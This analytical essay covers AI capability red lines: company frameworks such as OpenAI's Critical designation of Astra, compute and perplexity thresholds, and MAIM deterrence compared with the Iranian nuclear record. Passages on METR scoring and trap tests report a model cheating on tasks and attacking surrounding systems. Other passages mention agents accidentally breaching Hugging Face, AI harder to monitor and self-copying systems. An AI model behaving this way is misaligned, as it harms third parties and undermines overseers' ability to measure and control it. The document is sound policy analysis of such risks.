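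The disagreement depends on whether one company's restraint influences the others. Anthropic's record supports both sides. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of its first policy, and Anthropic says the principles behind these frameworks helped inform early rules in California, New York and the European Union. But Anthropic had also hoped its thresholds would lead companies and governments to agree about the risks, which mostly did not happen, and it found that governments acted slowly on safety.

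Version 3.1, in April 2026, stated that Anthropic remained free to pause whenever it thought fit. It did so in November, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the first stage of training its next model would move from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment (making AI behave as people intend). WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he denied that any particular incident had caused the delay and called six weeks "substantial", because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading eleven days earlier, rose 15.9 percent that day. One day's trading is weak evidence, but investors did not seem to think the delay would ruin the company.

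### OpenAI's Critical level

OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in December 2023 and replaced it in April 2025. The second version dropped the lower two of the four risk levels, which OpenAI said had played no practical part, and kept High and Critical. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion. The first version would have rated a model Critical for persuasion if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz agreed that society has to deal with much of the problem but thought OpenAI should still track it.

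OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI's ability to improve itself. At the High level, a model makes existing dangers significantly worse, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases the model. At the Critical level, a model creates a new kind of danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards while it is still developing the model. In cybersecurity a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

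- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working attacks on them, without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required the company to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards good enough for that level. It had not specified any in 2025, as the essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out. OpenAI said in the framework that it expected to update the document before any of its models became Critical. It could also lower its requirements if a rival released a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It would have to announce the change, show that the change did not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival.

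### GPT-6 Astra

In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. It later tested an upcoming model called Astra for a few days, and on 7 August its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not "rule out" the Critical level for Astra. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent, in which it uses tools to act on its own.

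In July, OpenAI's agents had accidentally broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Astra was not involved. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a two-week pause in some training and said the largest planned run was still on hold. It estimated that the new monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitored. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August.

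On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) designated Astra Critical. The model had scored 100 percent on a benchmark for exploiting known flaws, but OpenAI suspected it might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. Expert assessors also watched it take over a computer through a hardened browser and gain full control of a hardened operating system. Whether this amounts to "many" critical systems is a matter of judgement, and OpenAI chose the more cautious reading.

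Two days later OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra. It limited the strongest cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to extend them later to people doing defensive work. Ordinary users would get a version that refused more requests. OpenAI warned that its safeguards might also block legitimate work (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). The following table compares the 2025 framework with what OpenAI reported doing.

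| What the framework called for | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|
| Halt development until it had specified safeguards for the Critical level | Paused some training for two weeks and the largest run until 28 August; continued smaller runs under stricter controls |
| Adequate safeguards during development | Isolated higher-risk work from the internet, monitored all of Astra's use of tools, kept some work paused |
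| Update the framework before any model became Critical (an expectation) | Was rewriting it in August; judged Astra by the 2025 definition in September |
| Adequate safeguards before release | Judged that it had them and restricted the strongest functions |

If halting development means stopping all work on the model, OpenAI did not halt. On a looser reading, the halt only had to last until the company had specified its safeguards, and OpenAI could say that its August rules did that. But those rules appeared in blog posts, after the tests that had made them necessary, and gave outsiders no fixed standard to check them against. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) notes that most of the framework dated back to 2023. OpenAI wrote the framework's most important instruction before it had a model the instruction applied to, and decided what it meant after it had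 one.

The threshold did have an effect. OpenAI disclosed its suspicion within a day of forming it, delayed parts of the release and restricted what it sold. Some of the pause would probably have happened anyway because of the Hugging Face break-in, and the two causes are hard to separate. OpenAI kept to its stricter approach, pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September. By November it was holding back its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and requiring a safety review between research, internal use and public release, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

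### Counting operations

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations on decimal numbers). The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can change the threshold or designate a model that falls below it.

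In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report their training plans and safety test results to the government for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California adopted the 10²⁶ threshold in its Transparency in Frontier AI Act later that year. In 2023 outsiders estimated that training GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, took around 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The European threshold therefore covered a model already on sale, while the American one was meant for the next generation.

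Lawmakers chose computation because a developer can calculate it from its equipment. The total is the number of chips, multiplied by the operations each performs per second and by the length of the run:

$$10{,}000 \times (4 \times 10^{14}) \times (2.5 \times 10^{6}) = 10^{25}$$

So 10,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, reach the European threshold in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. The same chips would need more than nine months to reach the American threshold, while ten times as many would need about 29 days. A company knows these quantities before training begins, and an auditor can check them against equipment and electricity records. Models trained with more computation have also generally been more capable. Only a few companies can afford runs of this size, so the rule doesn't affect smaller developers.

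Training computation is only a loose guide to a model's ability, and nothing in particular changes when training passes 10²⁵ operations. Better methods produce more ability from the same number of operations. A developer can train a small model on a large one's answers and transfer much of the large model's skill with little computation, and a specialised model can be dangerous in one field after a short training run. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that advances in reasoning, meaning training a model to work through a problem in steps, could unlock new abilities with less training than before.

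Computation is easier to defend as a sign that a model needs testing than as a measure of danger. Anthropic used it that way in 2024, when it required a new assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which adjusts for better methods, or after six months of improvements to a finished model. The European and Californian laws also use computation to decide which companies must assess their models or publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and leave most of the detail about dangerous abilities to the company. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework explaining how its practices fit the Californian law and the EU's code of practice. That framework was still based on the company's own Preparedness Framework.

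### Measuring ability near a threshold

Thresholds on ability are closer to the danger itself but much harder to measure. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes in half its attempts. In 2026 METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. If a company had set a limit at 40 hours, Sol would have been well below it under one scoring method and well above it under the other two.

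None of the ways of scoring a cheating attempt is clearly right. Counting it as a failure underrates a model that could have done the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving it out removes the tasks on which the model tried to cheat, which may be the hardest. OpenAI found that Sol also tried to cheat when the company set traps in its hardest cybersecurity tasks. Without its usual safeguards, Sol targeted the surrounding systems in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did.

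Anthropic calls the problem a "zone of ambiguity". Its models began to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the models could help someone make a weapon. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still unclear, and by the time such studies finish it has a stronger model.

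Companies have responded by treating uncertain cases as if the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic applied safeguards on this basis, and OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra more than three weeks before it was sure. Google DeepMind (2025) applies safeguards before a model reaches its critical capability levels, and in April 2026 it added a further set of levels to track in some fields. Acting before certainty is sensible when the response is easy to make, but it is harder to sustain when the response is a long halt, because competitors can cite the same doubt as a reason to continue. Developers also have a growing financial incentive to conclude that their models have not crossed the threshold, and outsiders can seldom repeat their tests.

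### Calls for common limits

On 22 September 2025, as the UN General Assembly met, more than 200 scientists, politicians and other public figures, including ten Nobel laureates, issued the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. It urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on international limits that AI must not cross, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". The organisers gave examples, such as handing AI control of nuclear weapons or letting systems copy themselves without human approval, but left the choice of limits to governments. The call drew wide support because its signatories did not have to agree on where the limits lay. By early December 2026, governments had not reached such an agreement.

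The most detailed proposals for common limits that autumn came from the companies. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*, authorities could block models that posed unacceptable risks. Developers would also wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic had begun a voluntary wait of 14 days. Amodei also wanted a law to block training or deployment at capability thresholds when security had not kept up. This would require every company to follow the rule that Anthropic had withdrawn for itself in February, which is consistent with its argument that one company cannot pause alone. Critics objected that such rules could restrict competition and strengthen established companies.

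Hours later OpenAI's leaders proposed that developers agree on successive capability thresholds and on limits to how far AI may surpass people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* suggests basing the thresholds on perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

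*N* is the number of pieces, and *pᵢ* is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next. A model that gave every correct piece a probability of one in ten would score 10, and a better model would score lower. The first threshold would concern "monitorability", or how reliably other systems can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, because OpenAI finds that stronger models are harder to monitor.

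Perplexity takes little computing power to measure and improves steadily as models improve, so, like computation, it makes a better threshold than a judgement about weapons. But companies divide text into pieces differently, which affects the score. Suppose two models give a passage the same overall probability, with a natural logarithm of −2,000. The model that splits the passage into 1,000 pieces scores 7.4, and the one that splits it into 1,250 scores 5.0. The companies could agree on a common unit, but they would also need a test text that no model had seen in training.

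InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning, which a count of training operations can also miss. OpenAI published its own scores over time to encourage a common measure, but calculated them with internal software, and outsiders cannot verify them. Its proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would play.

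## What the Iranian record suggests for red lines on AI capability

The companies' proposals of late 2026 did not settle who would enforce a common limit on AI. An earlier proposal gave that task to rival states. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argued that a great power would sabotage a rival's project before letting it build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The paper called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. MAIM resembles American and Israeli policy on Iran more closely than company thresholds do, because it involves threatening an adversary with force over an unfinished technology.

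### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

A state that alone had superintelligence might develop weapons that defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent, and the rival could not rely on promises of peaceful use. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, think the most likely route to such a monopoly is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all AI research without people. Critics such as Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that the threat of sabotage would hold. He and Oscar Delaney have pointed out that the United States and China are only months apart in AI, so neither may ever gain a decisive lead. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion could turn a lead of months into one that nobody could close. The state running it might also lose control of the resulting AI, which would endanger its allies as well as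 its enemies.

Rivals would also have the means to intervene, because the largest AI projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres too big and too hot to bury easily. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of responses that starts with covert sabotage and rises through open cyberattacks and physical strikes to wider hostilities. They want states to explain this ladder to one another, track AI chips much as inspectors track enriched uranium, and use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections.

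Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states would attack before a rival succeeded, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation afterwards. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore compare MAIM to "the ongoing US preemption of Iran's nuclear-development efforts". They wrote three months after the June 2025 strikes and did not discuss the two decades of threats that preceded them.

The most detailed criticism is *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to prevent the development of advanced AI. It lists seven conditions for deterrence and objects mainly to the red line. AI models speed up AI research a little more each year, so a state could approach a recursion in small steps without giving rivals an obvious moment to act. If rivals waited until AI systems were visibly running the research,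 they would have very little time left. An earlier line would be no easier to monitor, because a model trained to write better software also becomes better at AI research, developers cannot predict how capable their next model will be, and they can improve it further after training. A foreign government would have to rely on spies to judge all this.

Inspections would help, but MIRI considers the plan for getting them circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish a breach that it needs inspections to detect.

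MIRI also doubts that sabotage would stop a project, since developers could go back to a saved copy of a damaged model. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* supports this doubt with a numerical model of air strikes on AI chips and the factories that make them. In the model, most strikes delayed superintelligence by roughly one to five years, and no strike in the last year before it would have arrived delayed it by more than three. Each year adds more computing power than the year before, so new chips soon make up for most of the losses. A government could recover much of the rest by giving all its surviving chips to the leading company.

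Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving time to respond. They also argue that deterrence does not need exact lines. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems willing to test that threshold. If talks leave a rival unsure, they say, early acts of sabotage can show that it has crossed a line. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, adds that Russia does not know exactly when a NATO country would shoot down one of its aircraft but is still more cautious than it would be if none ever did.

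The Iranian record only partly supports the argument for ambiguity. Successive American presidents threatened Iran over a "nuclear weapon" without defining one, and Iran has not been seen to build one. But Iran could not have known that nine bombs' worth of 60 percent uranium would be too much, and the uncertainty did not stop it from accumulating that much. The record gives less support to the claim that early sabotage conveys a limit. Days after the explosion at Natanz in April 2021, Iran announced that it would enrich to 60 percent for the first time. A covert attack comes with no statement of what its target should stop doing, and it can give the target a pretext to go further.

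MAIM also requires both sides to see superintelligence as a mortal threat before either acts. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) likewise holds that MAIM can work only if the important people already believe in it. Iran's leaders never doubted that Israel feared an Iranian bomb. By contrast, Delaney notes that many influential people in China doubt that today's methods will lead to superintelligence at all. He puts the chance that China would expect to be disempowered at about 70 percent, the chance that it would then attack at 60 percent, and the chance that the United States would back down at 60 percent. Multiplying these gives roughly a one in four chance that MAIM would slow AI development by at least six months. These are one analyst's guesses, but they show how many separate conditions MAIM depends on.

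### Where the comparison with enrichment holds

Writers often compare superintelligence to nuclear weapons, but few have used Iran as the example. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* mostly discusses comparisons with the first atomic bombs and the Cold War. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, wrote *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* while bombs were falling on Iran in June 2025. He supports an international agency for inspecting AI and thinks its job would be easier than the IAEA's in one respect. Nine states have nuclear weapons, while ASML alone makes the most advanced chip-making machines and TSMC dominates the manufacture of the chips. His main point, though, is that Iran was bombed even though it had capable inspectors whose basic findings hardly anyone disputed.

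Brundage calls the remaining difficulty a "last mile" problem. Inspectors could measure Iran's uranium but could not show whether it had decided to build a weapon, which was the question Israel and the United States disagreed on. In AI, he thinks inspectors could monitor the ten largest data centres, but would find it much harder to monitor the largest hundred or to find out whether a company had switched off a safety feature that slowed its research. He also suggests that some dangerous changes might take hours or even seconds, whereas the JCPOA was meant to provide a year's warning. Neither he nor Hendrycks and Khoja take the comparison further, so the points below are inferences from the two records.

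The most obvious difference is that enrichment has a single scale and AI capability does not. Enrichment runs from 0.7 percent to about 90 percent, and the separative work between any two levels can be calculated. An AI model can be dangerous in cybersecurity and harmless in biology, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that there is no clear point at which AI becomes as capable as people. But enrichment is only part of a state's ability to build nuclear weapons, which Brewer treats as a spectrum that includes skills as well as equipment, and governments never agreed on which point of that spectrum was too far. AI capability resembles the whole nuclear programme, including the parts that inspectors could not measure, more than it resembles the enrichment level.

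The two fields also differ in who does the measuring. Israeli officials who disagreed in 2013 about whether Iran had crossed Netanyahu's line were using the same IAEA figures. AI developers run most of their own tests, and some of those tests rely on staff opinion. In early 2026 Anthropic asked sixteen of its technical staff whether Claude Opus 4.6 could probably replace an entry-level researcher, given three months of work on its tools. Eleven thought it unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought it already could. When Anthropic followed up with the last five, it found that they had been thinking of a different test or had become more pessimistic on reflection, and it reported that none of the sixteen believed the model met the threshold. Anthropic may well have been right, but a rival government would have no reason to accept the result. A dispute over an AI red line would therefore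 begin with disagreement about the facts, rather than about what they meant, as in the Iranian disputes.

AI also advances faster than Iran's enrichment program did. Iran took fifteen years to go from 3.5 to 60 percent enrichment, long enough for governments to negotiate, impose sanctions, change their minds and start again. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models how quickly the time to respond could shrink during an agreed pause in AI development. In its example, the leading country is six months ahead when both countries stop, and a rival that secretly kept developing AI would need twelve months to catch up. Both countries keep installing chips during the pause, and their computing power doubles every six months. Quadrupling the computing power used for research only doubles its pace, so after two years the rival could do its own research about four times as fast and would need only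 5.7 months to catch up.

With a shorter response time, each side has to monitor the other more closely, which costs more. If the response time is below about 6.9 months, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than either country gains from the pause, so the agreement is no longer worth keeping.

| Assumption in Gan's example | How long an agreement remains worthwhile |
|---|---|
| Starting case | 18.9 months |
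| Both sides also carry out verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Not at all |

Gan presents these as illustrations, and they depend on assumed gains and costs. But the mechanism is familiar from the Iranian case. The JCPOA also began with a year's warning, but it limited centrifuges as well as uranium. A pause that freezes AI models while chips accumulate is like a nuclear deal that caps the enrichment level but lets Iran install unlimited centrifuges.

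A state can also give up or dilute its enriched uranium. Iran sent 11 tonnes to Russia and, under the interim deal, diluted its 20 percent enriched gas. The weights of an AI model, the numbers that training produces, fit on ordinary storage drives, and nobody can recall them once others have copies. They are closer to Iran's knowledge of how to run centrifuges, which worried Bush in 2007 and which no agreement or bombing removed. The parts of AI that governments can count, move and switch off are the chips and data centres.

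Finally, most company thresholds limit the company that wrote them. Israel and the United States had to make Iran believe a threat, whereas a company has to make others believe a promise. The company also decides for itself whether the promise applies, so it can weaken its own commitments in small steps. MAIM is a threat like Israel's, except that each side would both make the threat and be its target. That could make it easier to turn into an agreement. Delaney expects that if China were worried enough to attack American data centres, it would also accept limits on its own.

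### Reasons, quantities and access

With so many differences, no number carries over from Iran to AI. Some of the mistakes might.

The demand for zero enrichment was meant to keep Iran from learning to run centrifuges, but it stayed in Security Council resolutions for some eight years after Iran had learned. If those who draw a line record its purpose, others can see when it no longer serves that purpose and what should replace it. For example, a law covering models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations should state which abilities lawmakers expect at that size, so that their successors know to lower the number when better methods produce the same abilities with less computation. A recorded purpose can also help people see when enforcement is no longer justified. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Israel and the US strike Iran* (2026) argued that the second war hit a programme the first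 had largely neutralised, and that the second war's justification "has not kept pace with the facts on the ground".

The 3.67 percent cap, however, had no published reason and held for three and a half years. Rivals can often agree on a number even when they would never agree on why it matters, and insisting on a shared reason might have prevented a deal. This is a fair defence of governments not explaining a limit they negotiate, but a weaker one for a company or legislature, which does not have to bargain with an enemy over its red line.

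Iran did not raise its declared enrichment level after April 2021, but it expanded its capacity to make weapons-grade uranium, which the threats against 90 percent did not cover. By JINSA's estimate, the number of bombs' worth that Iran could make in a month doubled from four to eight between November 2022 and May 2024. AI has a similar gap, because a capability threshold describes what one copy of a model can do, but a developer with enough chips can run a hundred thousand copies. Hendrycks's example of a line, as MIRI quotes it, is "a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research", which sets a quantity as well as a level. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of ways to verify AI agreements, suggests how to measure the quantity. An agreement could limit the total computation, or the speed at which a set of chips can perform it. These two measures correspond roughly to the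 separative work Iran had already done and its capacity to do more.

The objection to basing red lines on quantities is that a quantity has no natural stopping place. Nothing happens when the 1,001st copy of an AI model starts running, just as nothing happened as Iran's stockpile grew from four bombs' worth of enriched uranium to nine. The same chips also serve ordinary customers. The lack of an obvious limit is a serious weakness in a unilateral threat, because the other side has to guess the number. It mattered much less in the JCPOA, where both sides had agreed on the number.

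Iran's cut in inspections in February 2021 mattered more than some of its enrichment, because inspectors can no longer verify any limit on its stockpile. No government had declared that reducing access would cross a red line. An AI agreement could specify in advance that expelling auditors, withholding test results or training in an undeclared data centre is itself a breach.

MIRI's point about circularity applies here, and the Iranian case raises a harder problem. Israel bombed plants that inspectors had visited two or three days earlier, so a state may reasonably think that openness to inspectors helps an attacker. Gan cites a general version of this argument by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who think arms control is rare because the transparency needed to prove compliance can itself threaten security. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) finds that mutual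 sabotage would need security in a narrow range, with AI projects secure enough to keep their models from terrorists but open enough for rival states to see what they were doing and interfere.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes to begin with confidence-building and transparency measures and add limits later. The Iranian record gives some support to that order. The JCPOA got inspectors into Natanz every day in return for sanctions relief, which threats had never done.

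### Distance, penalties and revision

In 2013 Iran let its stock of uranium gas enriched to 20 percent rise close to Netanyahu's limit. States do not always go right up to a limit, but whoever sets one should be able to live with a rival that does. A red line at fully recursive self-improvement in AI would not meet that standard if MIRI is right about how little time would remain to respond. MIRI would draw the line earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, both of which outsiders can see.

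MIRI accepts that setting a red line earlier would delay some of the benefits of AI. An earlier line is also harder to enforce. In the strike model, attacks on chip factories achieved most when they came early, when there would be least evidence to justify them. John Bolton's 2019 line at one year's breakout time had the same problem. A breach would still have left plenty of time to respond, so nobody thought it worth a war. Early lines therefore work better in agreements, where each side gets something for holding back, than as threats.

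Most threats against Iran also left the consequence unstated. An exception was the European governments' 2023 threat to restore UN sanctions, which they carried out in 2025. OpenAI's instruction to halt development at its Critical level was less definite, because it depended on safeguards the company had not yet specified.

Obama's advisers objected that a stated response lets the other side choose when a war starts, and the European example is not a complete success, because the sanctions returned without any known enrichment to 90 percent. Whoever draws a red line may also abandon a drastic response when the time comes, as Anthropic abandoned its general promise to pause. That is a reason to choose a response they would actually carry out. A six-week delay or a restricted release sounds weak compared with a halt, but AI companies have done both.

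Governments will want to change any red line on AI capability, probably within a year or two. The JCPOA's parties changed how they counted the stockpile in 2016 but kept the decision confidential for months, which critics could fairly object to. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites START, the 1991 nuclear treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, as a precedent for allowing changes openly. The treaty ran for fifteen years, with an optional five-year extension, and let either side withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests.

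Limits on AI would need shorter periods than that. In Gan's starting case, a first review after two years would come too late. But a clause that allows a limit to be revised also allows it to be loosened. Anthropic published its reasons for dropping the pledge to pause, and many outsiders still thought it had broken its word. The JCPOA's published expiry dates gave its opponents their best argument. Publishing a change lets others respond before they have relied on the old limit, but it does not make the change a good one.

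### The years gained

Defenders of imperfect red lines can concede their flaws and still argue that they were worth having. By December 2026, nearly 24 years after inspectors first went to Natanz, nobody had shown that Iran had a nuclear weapon. For more than three years, the JCPOA kept Iran about a year away from having enough material for a bomb. If a better line had taken five more years to agree on, Iran might have been much closer to a weapon by then.

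It is hard to say how many of those years the lines produced. American intelligence judged that Iran had stopped its weapons programme in 2003, before most of the limits existed, and that Khamenei had not restarted it by March 2025. Sanctions and sabotage also slowed the work. The lines also did harm, because Iran could comply by staying at 60 percent, and this is part of the reason there is now a large stock of enriched uranium that nobody can measure.

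Hendrycks and Khoja defend MAIM on the same ground. They expect it to hold off superintelligence for some years, until states can build a system they can verify, but not to last as long as nuclear deterrence has. The value of that delay depends on how people use it. In Gan's model, a year of ordinary safety research cuts the risk at every later level of capability by almost two thirds, though he chose the figures to fit a scenario. *Against racing to AGI* cites the possibility that several years of stable deterrence would make advanced AI more likely to be misaligned. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* also warns that time gained by air strikes would be of limited use, because the attacked country would probably take over its AI companies and carry on. Governments reached the JCPOA less than three years after Netanyahu drew his line in 2012, but in the about seven years between 2018 and the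 bombing they reached no agreement to replace it.
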